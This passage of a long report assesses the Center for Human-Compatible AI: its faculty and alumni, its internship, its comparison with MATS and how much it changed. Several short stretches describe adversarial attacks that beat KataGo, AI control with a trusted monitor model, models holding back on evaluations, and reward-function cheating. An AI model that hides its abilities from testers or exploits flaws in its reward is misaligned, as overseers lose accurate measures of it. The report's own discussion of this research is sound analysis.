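Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that has no formal connection with the Berkeley center despite the similar name. In May 2023 the nonprofit published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement made the same broad point as Russell's *Human Compatible* but proposed no remedy. Hendrycks's own research at Berkeley mostly concerned how models perform in unfamiliar situations and how to measure their behavior, rather than assistance games.

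The professors have stayed closer to the center's theory. Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on CIRL and the off-switch game, co-wrote the 2023 study of raters who want different things. In 2026, Fernández Fisac's group at Princeton published work on learning preferences from a single action.

Alumni who became professors also train students, some of whom join the center. Julian Yocum studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT and started a doctorate at the center in 2024. Biyik was Sadigh's student at Stanford before Russell and Dragan supervised him as a postdoc. Alumni at companies can influence widely used products, but they usually cannot supply the center with new researchers in this way.

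### Dragan and the rest of the faculty

Of the center's faculty, Dragan has moved closest to the training of a leading AI model. She joined Google DeepMind as head of safety and, according to Shah's interview, published in June 2026 but recorded some months earlier, now co-leads Gemini's post-training. In that stage, a company uses RLHF and related methods to turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. A profile on FAR.AI's website, *Anca Dragan*, still lists her as director of AI safety and alignment, along with her post at Berkeley. Shah reports to her, so his account is probably more reliable.

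In *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at a machine learning conference in July 2025, Dragan described her career as an attempt to work out what a reward ought to be. She said this had concerned her more than how to maximize the reward in her work on robot arms, self-driving cars and Gemini. The same question is behind inverse reward design and much of the center's other research. Dragan can now apply what she learned from it to a product used around the world. Her having the job is not evidence that she has done so, and a post-training team also has to make the model fast, fluent and popular.

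Two psychologists on the center's faculty list, Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, moved from Berkeley to Princeton. Fernández Fisac, who led the kitchen study that Griffiths helped to supervise, also went to Princeton.

### From wrestling robots to Go

One line of research grew beyond the center after its author left. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) asked whether an opponent could defeat a well-trained program just by behaving strangely. Earlier attacks on neural networks usually altered the input directly, for example by changing a few pixels in a picture. An opponent in a game cannot edit what the other player sees, but can choose how to move.

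Gleave and colleagues used games between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. They kept the runner's program fixed and trained a new blocker against it by reinforcement learning. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell over and waved its limbs, and the runner often stumbled without being touched. The new blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. When the researchers prevented the runner from seeing its opponent's position, the runner nearly always won, which shows that the blocker's strange movements had been confusing it.

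These runners were not especially good, so better programs might not share their weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. By then Gleave was running FAR.AI. Dennis, Russell and the Berkeley roboticist Sergey Levine co-authored both this paper and the first.

The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go badly. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, though a competent amateur would have seen the danger.

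Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, copied the trick without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He now leads frontier safety technology at FAR.AI, according to the organization's home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*.

FAR.AI then tested whether anyone could repair the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defenses, and trained new attackers against each:

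| Defense | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| KataGo practiced on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| KataGo and the attackers trained against each other for nine rounds | 81% |
| A new Go program used a different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defenses stopped the old attack, but none stopped the new ones. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. This is discouraging because Go is an easy case for a defender. The rules are fixed, the program is extremely strong, and Go programs normally train against opponents.

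The results also apply to reward learning. A machine that maximizes a learned reward function searches for whatever scores well, including the function's mistakes, much as the attacker searched for KataGo's. If training a network on its known mistakes leaves similar ones, patching a reward function each time someone notices a cheat may not be enough. The analogy is limited because the attacker could play as many games as it needed against a program that stayed the same, whereas a company can update its reward function during training, as Anthropic has done.

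The center's students began the project with Russell as a co-author, but by 2024 it had its own staff and funding at FAR.AI.

### Do safety researchers at AI companies reduce risk?

If about a third of the center's graduates work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the value of training them depends partly on whether safety researchers do any good there. Critics fear that these researchers speed up a dangerous race by making the models more useful, and that their presence makes the companies look more responsible than they are.

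Shah told 80,000 Hours that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in what happens technically to make AI safe. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from fast answers to fluency in many languages, and a change that improves safety may damage something unrelated. A company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advises outsiders to think of companies as apathetic rather than hostile. Someone has to show the company exactly what to change and that nothing else will get worse, and an employee is usually best placed to do this.

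Shah said that the most useful outside research for his team came from Redwood Research, where Chan once worked. Redwood studied *AI control*, which means ways of using a model safely even if it is trying to do harm, for instance by having a weaker but more trustworthy model check its actions. Google DeepMind expects to rely on arguments based on AI control to justify its use of Gemini inside the company.

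The history of RLHF gives some support to the worry about speeding up the race. Researchers concerned about machines with the wrong objectives helped develop the method, which then made language models much more useful as products. Shah said that practical alignment research looks very similar to research on making models more capable. He also guessed that MONA might improve a model's abilities as well as its honesty, since the model learns from step-by-step feedback which of its actions were good. A company is more likely to adopt a safety method that improves its product, but that method also helps it compete.

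Shah's team has no veto over model releases. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wants to release a model that the team considers unsafe, Pichai's decision stands. Shah would take his concern to Dragan, who could recommend against the launch if she agreed. He rejects the idea that the team needs a veto, because he thinks that would treat colleagues as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

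That arrangement depends on who makes the decisions. Shah pointed out that Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind partly out of concern for safety, and that it funded a safety team long before it had to. In August 2026, after the interview, Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, would take over as head. Kavukcuoglu may listen to the safety team just as carefully, but its influence now depends on him.

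Shah is equally doubtful about binding companies with written promises. He gave the example of training data, where two or three years earlier many researchers wanted companies to train models on more AI safety papers so that the models could help with the research. Many now want such papers removed, because they may teach a model how a malicious AI behaves and which safeguards it would have to evade. A company that had promised to include them would have been stuck with a bad policy. He added that companies drop inconvenient promises anyway, citing Anthropic, which softened the language of its safety policy.

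These are reasonable objections to badly chosen promises. But if a company's promises don't bind it and its safety team can only advise, outsiders have little to rely on except its executives' judgment. Shah's answer is to have outside auditors with enough access to examine a company's tests in detail. He also praised AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of companies' safety practices that Zach Stein-Perlman runs largely alone, and said such work would be one of his top two choices if he changed careers.

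When Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a report on its dangerous abilities, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had left out important evidence. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put several of the complaints to Shah. Gemini had solved 11 of 12 challenges in one test of hacking skills, but Google concluded that the model was below the company's danger threshold, relying heavily on a second test for which it published no figures.

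Shah replied that the second test was good enough for a decision but still changing too much to publish. He said the report was meant to record that Google had formally judged the model safe, not to let readers check that judgment. He also refused to spend his team's time on details that would mainly signal good intentions. Wiblin said a cynic would find it convenient that a test could be good enough to clear a model but not to describe.

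Shah's explanation is plausible, because developers do revise tests as models improve. But readers have to trust Google's experts to accept it. This is how respected researchers can lend a company credibility that outsiders can't check. An auditor who saw the unpublished figures could settle the matter without Google having to write a paper about every test.

The team's closeness to the product also affects what it considers practical. Shah thinks many tests of dangerous abilities don't need to happen before every launch. He argued that AI progresses fairly smoothly, so if last month's model was well below the threshold, this month's probably is too. Requiring the tests before launch also gives a company a reason to make them quick instead of thorough. He made an exception for a model's willingness to do harm, which a small change in post-training could alter sharply. The argument is sound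 as long as progress stays smooth and the safety margin is wide, but outsiders would need to see the margin to know whether the argument holds.

It is unclear how many colleagues safety researchers persuade. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about what had changed their minds on AI risk. Shah recalled that all but one named an advance in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. So the safety team's influence probably comes more from the systems it builds and the advice it gives than from persuasion.

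Much of the disagreement is about how likely ordinary methods are to work. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to devote a career to, but not likely, partly because companies train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month. If a model learned to cheat on such tasks, its goal would be a high score within that time, which wouldn't require taking over the world. He accepts that short-term cheating might still develop into the pursuit of long-term goals. If he is right about the odds, putting known safeguards into widely used models is among the most useful things a graduate could do, but if those safeguards are likely to fail, the same work may mainly give executives the confidence to continue.

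People who share Shah's view are more likely to take a job like his, so the opinions of company safety researchers are not an independent check on it. A better test is whether companies ever give up something valuable for the sake of safety. Shah said Google DeepMind tests its models before every launch for present-day harms, such as inciting violence, and does not release any that score too badly. A launch that the company canceled under this policy would be stronger evidence than the policy itself.

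## Where the interns went

The center has had about three times as many interns as doctoral graduates. The internship began in 2017, and CHAI's people page lists 60 interns as former and 13 as current, though some of the 13 came in 2024 or earlier. A few others appear only in old announcements or are listed under jobs they later held at the center. In all, the center has named at least 77 interns, or roughly eight a year, including a few people it has also called collaborators or visiting scholars.

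### How the internship works

An internship usually lasts 12 to 16 weeks. The center pays $5,000 a month to interns in Berkeley and $3,500 to remote interns, and its 2023 and 2025 calls for applications listed the same rates. An intern in Berkeley earns about $14,000 to $18,000 in total. Open Philanthropy's grant for interns helps cover this pay. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists the grant as $1,050,000 after an update in May 2025, about twice the original amount.

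*CHAI internship applications are open (due Nov 13)* (2023) describes four stages of selection. The center first reviews each applicant's motivation, grades, experience and research potential, then gives a programming test. Mentors interview the applicants who interest them and make offers separately, so an applicant with several offers chooses among them.

The mentors are mostly doctoral students and postdocs. Most interns join a project that a mentor has in mind, so what they study depends on who is mentoring that year. In a recent list of ten mentors from CHAI, only Mark Bedaywi, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on learning algorithms for assistance games, describes helping a user whose preferences are uncertain at first. Ben Plaut works on a related problem, training machines to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Others work on healthcare data, social media or the inner workings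 of neural networks. The center also has a few policy interns; CHAI (2024) advertised for students who could turn policy goals into technical requirements.

The number of applicants does not seem to be public. The 2017 and 2018 cohorts had nine interns in total, according to CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019). The 2021 cohort was the largest up to then, with 13 interns and three collaborators, all working remotely (CHAI, 2021).

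Applying takes little time. One student who applied for 2026 spent an hour on the form and two on the test (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). The same student spent 22 hours applying to MATS, the training program where Williams and Carroll's study of manipulative chatbots began. In its 2026 round, the center invited every applicant to the second stage by mistake, rejected the unsuccessful ones an hour later, and rejected them again the following week.

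Most intern projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, an AI-generated notice for job seekers. Workshops are side meetings at large conferences that accept short or unfinished work more readily than the main program does.

### Papers that interns wrote

Some interns did much more than this. Five of the center's papers on assistance games and reward learning closely match the projects that interns came to work on:

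| Paper | Intern | Mentor | Internship project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, on the intact vase | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Rohin Shah | Learning preferences from the state of the world |
| Skalse and colleagues, on what unlimited data leaves open | Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Adam Gleave | The theory of reward learning |
| Lang and colleagues, on raters who see only part of what happened | Leon Lang | Erik Jenner, Scott Emmons | Assistance games with limited information |
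| Garber and colleagues, on the off switch | Andrew Garber | Scott Emmons | Assistance games where the machine sees more than the person |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, on AssistanceZero | Lukas Berglund | Cassidy Laidlaw | A benchmark for assistance games with unknown goals |

Interns were first authors on three of these papers. Two other interns co-wrote papers on subjects different from their internship projects. Yawen Duan, who had studied whether learned reward functions still work in new settings, joined the team that beat KataGo. Shivam Singhal, who had worked on recommender systems, co-wrote the paper on proxies that stop working.

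Russell's list of the center's papers from 2020 and 2021 has more examples. David Lindner extended the work on the intact vase to more complex environments and presented the result at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Johannes Treutlein's paper, at another major machine learning conference, was about how agents that have never met can coordinate, as in the blue button example. Charlotte Roman, a doctoral student who used game theory to study traffic, led a paper on investing in cooperation.

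Pedro Freire wrote a workshop paper offering simple tests for reward learning algorithms. In another workshop paper, Eric Michaud looked for ways to find faults in a learned reward function without training an agent on it and, unlike the EPIC distance, without knowing the true reward. In a later round, Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman studied how a machine should learn from people with different areas of expertise. Russell reports that their paper won an award at a safety workshop.

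Interns did a good part of the center's research while it trained them. They were also cheap, as each was paid less than $20,000, although the students who supervised them had less time for their own work.

### From intern to doctoral student

Four of the 20 doctoral students listed on CHAI's page are former interns. Jenner interned in 2021, while studying for a master's degree in Amsterdam, and worked on making reward functions easier to interpret. He started his doctorate in 2022 and soon began mentoring Lang. Julian Yocum, a former student of Hadfield-Menell, spent his internship studying how AI agents negotiate contracts in Minecraft, and now takes interns himself.

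Michelle Li spent two years at Waymo, the self-driving car company, between the internship and the doctorate. Treutlein took a master's degree at Toronto after his internship, then was a MATS scholar in the summer of 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, before starting at Berkeley that autumn. Both programs can count him as a success, so adding up their alumni would count him twice.

Two early interns also returned to the center. Steven Wang became a research engineer, and Alex Turner, who had been a doctoral student at Oregon State, became a research fellow.

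For these people, the internship served as a long interview in which mentors saw how they did research and they learned what a doctorate at the center would be like. But the 2021 interns included students from Cambridge, MIT and ETH Zürich, some of whom could probably have entered a good doctoral program without the internship.

### Barnes and METR

Beth Barnes was in the first cohort, in 2017. She had studied computer science at Cambridge, where she co-founded a student society concerned with the long-term future. The society set up a group in the UK Parliament to speak for future generations. At the center she wrote code for inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design, and proved some of the algorithms' properties.

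She next worked at DeepMind as an assistant to its chief scientist. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked there on scaling laws, which researchers use to forecast how AI will improve. She then joined OpenAI, where she helped set safety targets and studied how people could supervise AI on work they cannot easily check.

She left OpenAI in 2022 to start ARC Evals, a team at the research center run by Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on RLHF. The team became a separate nonprofit called METR in December 2023. Wikipedia's *METR* describes tests of several OpenAI and Anthropic models, some of them before release. METR measures how well a model can carry out long tasks on its own, because a model that can't is less able to cause a catastrophe by itself.

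Such a test can be misleading if the model could do better than it does. A weak result might mean that the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, or that the model held back. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Filan (2024) interviewed Barnes about topics including whether models show their full abilities.

METR is probably the most influential organization founded by a former intern, but the center's contribution to it is hard to see. METR tests what AI models can do, whereas its founder's project at the center was about learning what people want. Her work on forecasting at DeepMind and on safety targets at OpenAI prepared her much more directly. The internship may still have helped her get the job at DeepMind.

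### Nanda, Casper and Benton

Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper worked with Daniel Filan on understanding how neural networks work internally. One of Filan's questions was how *clusterable* a network is, meaning how well its neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Researchers might be able to study the groups of a clusterable network one at a time, but only if each group also does a distinct job, which the connections alone do not establish.

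Casper was then a Harvard undergraduate, already doing research in a laboratory there. He and another intern, Shlomi Hod, co-wrote Filan's paper *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. Casper later went to MIT for a doctorate under Hadfield-Menell, a graduate of the center.

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and spent the next year trying different kinds of safety research. He worked on theory at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with Michael Cohen, later a postdoc at the center, and on learning from unreliable labels at DeepMind. He then interned at the center in 2021. After that he made his career in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, working at Anthropic before going on to lead a team at Google DeepMind.

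The internship may have mattered to Nanda because he kept working on its subject. But he had already committed a year to AI safety and had worked at two other well-known places, so he would very likely have stayed in the field without it.

Joe Benton had less experience of AI safety. He had completed a master's in mathematics at Cambridge, helped with research in algebraic geometry and interned at the trading firm Jane Street. At the center he worked on agents that ask for more information when they need it, which is close to Russell's idea of a machine that checks before it acts. He then began a doctorate in statistical machine learning at Oxford, and later joined Anthropic to work on alignment. His career is better evidence for the internship's value than Nanda's, because he could realistically have gone into trading instead.

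### The other former interns

These four are much better known than most of the interns. The table covers all 60 people the page lists as former interns, so it leaves out Li and Wang, who are listed elsewhere on the page.

| Latest post found | Former interns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Turner, Lindner, Nanda and Matthew Rahtz (Google DeepMind); Benton (Anthropic) | 5 |
| Safety organizations | Barnes (METR) | 1 |
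| Government institutes | – | 0 |
| Doctoral programs | Jenner, Treutlein and Yocum (the center); Casper (MIT); Chris Cundy (Stanford); Pavel Czempin (Southern California); Sören Mindermann (Oxford) | 7 |
| Outside the field | – | 0 |
| Untraced | | 47 |

Some of these positions are old. Cundy, for example, had started at Stanford by January 2019 and has presumably left. For the 47 untraced interns, the center's page lists only what they were doing around the time of the internship or planned to do next. Many have surely moved on, and some may well work at government institutes or frontier labs.

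The table therefore can't show what share of interns stayed in the field. Even if all 13 traced interns still work in AI, the share could be anywhere from 22 percent, if everyone else left, to 100 percent, if everyone else stayed. The 13 are also a biased sample, because someone who joins Google DeepMind is easier to trace than someone who becomes a software engineer at a bank. The center could answer much of this question with a short survey of its former interns.

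### Whom the center selected

The 60 biographies are better evidence of who the interns were when they arrived. Roughly three quarters were undergraduates, master's students or recent graduates of those programs. Eight came from Berkeley itself. Ten had studied at Cambridge in England, which is a lot for a program in California. Cambridge has many strong mathematicians, but personal connections may also have played a part. In *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*, a post on an AI safety forum, the center's assistant director (martinfukui, 2019) said that the center relied partly on word of mouth.

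Many interns were interested in AI safety before they came. According to their biographies, ten helped run a student or local group on AI safety, existential risk or effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. Seven worked for, or received funding from, other groups concerned with AI safety. Nanda had been at two of these groups, Jun Shern Chan had studied the safety of language models at New York University, and the Future of Humanity Institute paid for Skalse's doctorate. It is unclear whether Cundy and Mindermann, two of the seven, did their other work before or after the internship.

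One person appears in both groups, so the total is 16 of the 60, or 27 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the biographies are short and other people describe a strong interest in AI safety without mentioning any group.

The interns' later success is hard to interpret because the center chose people for their grades, programming ability and motivation, which would have helped them anyway. A fair test would compare interns with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If nearly as many of those applicants ended up in AI safety, the internship changed little.

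The interns most likely to have changed direction are those who came from other work. Edmund Mills had a doctorate on materials for fuel cells. Davis Foote had left Google's medical imaging team in 2019, resolved never to touch a computer again, and ended up studying manipulation by recommender systems with Micah Carroll. Rahtz was already committed to the field when he came in 2018, but he said the experience "makes you question beliefs you didn't realize were there to be questioned", and he left with a different view of which research was valuable. The center chose to publish his remark, so it may not be typical.

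### Comparison with MATS

MATS is much larger than the center's internship and publishes more about its alumni. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it had trained 446 people in four years, nearly six times the number of interns the center has named since 2017. About 80 percent of MATS alumni work directly on AI safety or security, and around 10 percent have co-founded startups in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

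A MATS fellow receives $15,000 for 12 weeks, slightly more than the center pays for the same period. MATS also provides housing, meals, $12,000 for computing and a manager to help with the research. Its mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many other organizations, so fellows can meet people who may later hire them. The center's interns mostly meet doctoral students and professors, which may suit someone who wants a doctorate.

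The 80 percent figure comes from MATS's advertisement for its own program, and it doesn't show how many alumni would have worked on AI safety anyway. If 70 percent would have, for example, MATS changed the careers of about 45 of its 446 fellows, not 357.

In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10 percent of alumni reported that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. Eight percent thought it had made their publication much better. These effects are useful but far more modest than the career figures. According to an analysis of a later survey, sent out in 2025, the 123 people who replied were disproportionately successful and engaged with the program, and their views of how much it helped are subjective.

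"Working on AI safety" can also mean several things. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed scholars who had stayed on for further research. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing some related work. But a third were doing independent research, which is less secure than a job.

The center's early interns had fewer alternatives. MATS did not exist in 2017. For late 2025, yeedrag lists 13 programs a student could consider, including the center's. A student the center rejects today can apply to the others, so a place there probably makes less difference than it did for Barnes's cohort.

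Some of those other programs now rely on people the center trained. Filan is a research manager at MATS. Lindner, the former intern, interviewed yeedrag for Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, and Emmons, the center's former doctoral student, made the offer as a mentor there. Yeedrag accepted while still waiting to hear from the center.

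## How much would have happened without the center

The center probably made the most difference in its early years, when it had few substitutes. How much difference it made depends on what would have taken its place.

If Berkeley had never opened the center, Russell, Dragan and Abbeel would still have been professors there and could have raised money for the same research. If Open Philanthropy had also refused the grant, they would have had to rely on other funders. A donor would also want to know what the same money could have done for other safety work, because the center could have made a large difference at Berkeley and still have been a poor use of the money.

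### What came before the launch

Russell began work on assistance games before the center opened in late August 2016. He and Dragan taught their first graduate course on human-compatible AI that spring, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues released the CIRL paper in June. The first version of the off-switch paper appeared on November 24, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, so much of the thinking behind it probably predates the center too.

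Russell was also warning about advanced AI well before then. He gave his London talk in 2013 and co-chaired a workshop on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico in 2015.

Many of the center's best-known graduates were already at Berkeley when it opened. Of the 13 former doctoral students for whom CHAI gives a starting year, five began before 2016 and three in 2016. People normally apply for an American doctorate the winter before they start, so the three who began in 2016 had presumably chosen Berkeley before the center existed. The other five, Milli, Gleave, Hendrycks, Toyer and Watkins, could have applied because of it, though Hendrycks and Watkins each had at least one adviser from outside the center's faculty.

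Using the launch date as the cutoff slightly overstates how much happened without help. Open Philanthropy discussed a grant with Russell several times before 2016 and began concrete talks about a center that year, so he may have been planning around the money when he taught the course. But a course and a theoretical paper need little money, and Russell already had some funding.

Some of the work the center reports would clearly have gone ahead without it. The publication list in Russell's 2020 report includes a paper by Joseph Halpern, a founding investigator based at Cornell, on how computers in a network can choose a leader. Other papers on the list are about the computational difficulty of deciding what caused an event. Halpern was an established professor with his own research program, and these papers have little to do with controlling AI.

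Andrew Critch would almost certainly have worked on AI safety without the center, since he was already doing so at MIRI. He took leave from MIRI to help launch the center and BERI, and in March 2018 he became the center's first research scientist.

Without the center, one of Critch's proofs would probably still exist but have fewer academic readers. It concerns two programs that can read each other's code and would both gain by cooperating. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Critch proved that programs with limited computing power can settle on cooperation this way, even though the condition seems to lead to an endless regress. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured the result, and Critch first worked out the proof there, but he took it through peer review at the center.

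### What the professors could not have done alone

Russell and Dragan could have supervised students on these topics without a center, but it would have been harder to provide a community. Russell reports that the center's students valued its informal side even more than its seminars and courses. They mentored one another, argued, and felt free to choose research for moral reasons.

Rohin Shah is the best example of someone who may have needed the center. He moved there from programming languages in the autumn of 2017, already convinced that safe AI was important. The center gave him a place to work on it, but doesn't get credit for convincing him.

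Without the center, Rohin Shah might have asked Russell or Dragan to supervise him anyway, or left Berkeley for a safety organization. He might also have finished his original doctorate and then changed fields. In that case the center brought his safety research forward by perhaps two or three years. In those years he wrote the paper on the intact vase and started the *Alignment Newsletter*, which began as emails inside the center and became public in April 2018. The newsletter needed almost no money, but it needed colleagues who wanted to read it.

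The center deserves less credit for Fernández Fisac, because the course that first interested him came before the launch. That credit belongs to Russell and Dragan as teachers. Sadigh came to the center through a research collaboration with Dragan that could also have happened without it. Russell counts 33 of the 44 papers that Sadigh wrote between July 2016 and September 2020 as directly related to the center's goals, so she shared its interests, but she may have got them from Dragan or already had them.

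The center may also have drawn students to Berkeley. By 2020 the admissions committee of the Berkeley AI lab had noticed more applicants mentioning the center in their statements, and a record six new students joined that autumn to work with Russell and Dragan. Russell gives no figures for the applications. Applicants tailor their statements to each university, so a mention of the center shows only that they had heard of it and thought mentioning it would help their application.

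A student who chose Berkeley because of the center might have worked on AI safety anyway. Daniel Filan, for example, worked with three other researchers in 2016 on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve. He would probably have kept working on AI safety if he had gone elsewhere for his doctorate. Michael Dennis worked in theoretical computer science before he joined the center, so the center is more likely to have changed his direction.

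### Can people tell what changed them?

The center's annual workshop might have influenced more people than its doctoral program. Attendance rose from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when the workshop moved online because of the pandemic. Russell reports that a little over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop.

If everyone answered, the figure represents more than 75 people. But Russell does not give the response rate, and if only a third answered, it could represent fewer than 30. People who found the workshop useful were more likely to answer. "Significant changes" could mean anything from leaving a job to adding a section to a paper. The center invited people whom earlier participants had recommended, so most already had a strong interest in the subject.

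Such answers are unreliable even when people are honest, as a much larger survey showed. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people on what had helped them do more good. Most worked on or were interested in problems that affect the long-term future, including AI. Rose describes the results in *Introduction & Takeaways*.

Respondents to the survey first named the most important factors in their lives without seeing a list, and later rated 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves by choosing a listed item they had not named earlier as more important than one they had. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people saw its name on the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of it themselves. Rose suspects that people who are asked whether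 an organization helped them sometimes answer whether they like it.

The center's question about its workshop presumably named the workshop, so the same thing could have happened there. Rose also points out that people may misremember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones. This error could make the center look more or less important. A graduate who now cares about AI safety may believe that he always did, and so give the center too little credit.

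A better test would compare the plans participants reported before the workshop with what they were doing a year later. It would also include similar people who had not attended.

### If the money had not come

In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give the center substantial support in the near future. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, or $0.7 million to $1 million a year, compared with the $1.1 million a year that Open Philanthropy provided. But these grants were very competitive, and a decision would not have come until some months after January 2017. A successful application could have replaced most of the first grant, about a year late.

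If the application had failed, Russell would have had about $150,000 a year from the Leverhulme Trust, plus whatever remained of his smaller grants. He and Dragan could still have recruited students, but they would have had to pay more of them from grants for other research. Some of those students would probably have studied robotics or machine learning without a focus on safety. A smaller center might have opened a few years later, since Tallinn was giving money by 2020.

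A January 2022 survey by BERI gives a rough idea of how extra support affects university research. BERI asked people it had helped what would have happened to their projects without that help. On average, they thought that 35 percent of the projects would not have happened, and that another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time or effort.

These answers cover 14 university groups, not the center alone. BERI sent the survey to 58 people and got 28 replies. The averages count each respondent equally, whether BERI helped them with one project or ten. Still, it is plausible that most of the projects would have happened without BERI and that its help saved researchers time. The survey also provides little evidence about the main grants, because only about $3 million of Open Philanthropy's money for the center went through BERI.

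The 2021 renewal was less urgent than the first grant. The center's spending fell from about $2 million in 2019 to $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, partly because the pandemic reduced its costs. At the end of 2020 it had about $3.9 million in cash and pledges, which would have lasted until about the middle of 2023 given what it later spent and planned to spend. So the renewal probably made little difference to the center's work in 2021 and 2022, except to give it the confidence to take on students for five years. It mattered much more from 2023, but by then interest in AI safety had grown and other donors might have been easier to find.

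### What outsiders concluded

Open Philanthropy had followed the center for more than four years when it decided on the renewal, which was a little over twice the size of the launch grant. The renewal is a favorable verdict from a funder that knew the center well, but Open Philanthropy explains only what the new money was for, not what the first grant had achieved. A funder can also reasonably renew a grant to avoid wasting what a working center has built, even if it would not start the same center again.

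It also doesn't say whether its 2016 forecast about the center's spending and reputation came true. The center spent about $2 million in 2019, which suggests it was at least close to the forecast's threshold of $2 million a year.

Founders Pledge recommended the center and three other organizations in a report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to the EA Forum. This recommendation was not independent of Open Philanthropy's judgment, so it adds little evidence beyond the renewal.

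Open Philanthropy's survey looks less favorable to the Berkeley center, which is not among the influences that Rose names as doing best, or nearly as well, across several measures. Those that did best were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. OpenAI, the Center for Applied Rationality and the website LessWrong did nearly as well.

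The center could be missing from the published survey results for reasons other than a lack of influence. Open Philanthropy published only the leading results, and the center may not have been one of the 34 influences on the list. The survey covered every kind of work on the long-term future, while the center trained a few dozen people in one field. The survey also mostly captured influences from 2015 to 2018, when the center was new or did not exist. And someone whom Russell or Dragan had inspired in conversation might have named the professor instead of the center. When Rose counted people's top factors, conversations and other direct contact with particular people got about 30 percent of the credit given to named influences, compared with 40 percent for organizations.

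The survey is therefore weak evidence against a large effect on the center's own students, and better evidence that the center was not a major route into the wider community. The survey left out people who had considered such work and given it up, so it would also have missed anyone the center discouraged.

The center did well by the usual measures of research. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) covers research on the safety of "transformative AI", AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It lists the center among the four largest producers of technical papers from 2016 to 2020, along with DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It also ranks the center second in citations for technical work among the organizations compared.

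These totals favor organizations like the center. Riedel and Deibel found many of the papers by asking safety organizations what they had produced, so they were likely to miss papers by researchers outside those organizations. They also warn that citations measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance.

A discussion below their article came closer to the counterfactual question. One of the compilers doubted that some of Hendrycks's papers belonged in the database, because they might have appeared even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. A commenter, evidently the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, agreed that similar papers would probably have come out within three years. But he thought this test was unreasonably strict, and said that most of the papers from the center and DeepMind would fail it too.

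Steinhardt called the center's papers great, and he meant to defend junior researchers, including Hendrycks, whom he advised, not to criticize the center. He admitted to being biased, but his remark is still informative because he knew the field well and his test is demanding. He imagined the field without anyone who worries about transformative AI, whereas without the center, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and others could still have done the work. If most of the center's papers would have had close equivalents within three years even without all of those people, they would probably have had them at least as soon if only the center were missing.

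A three-year delay can matter in a field that moves this quickly. A warning about raters who see only part of what happened is more useful before companies train their assistants than after. But delaying much of the center's theory would have made little difference so far, because AI companies have hardly used it. Assistance games are among the harder ideas to replace, since few other groups were working on them, though Fern's group had published a similar model in 2014. The founding work on assistance games came before the center's launch, so the center's own contribution was to keep a group working on the idea for the next ten years, which led to AssistanceZero and the studies of assistants that hide things.

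### How many researchers did the center add?

The rough estimate below of the center's effect on careers compares what happened with a world where the same professors worked at Berkeley without the center or Open Philanthropy's money. The percentages are guesses, chosen to give reasonable low and high figures.

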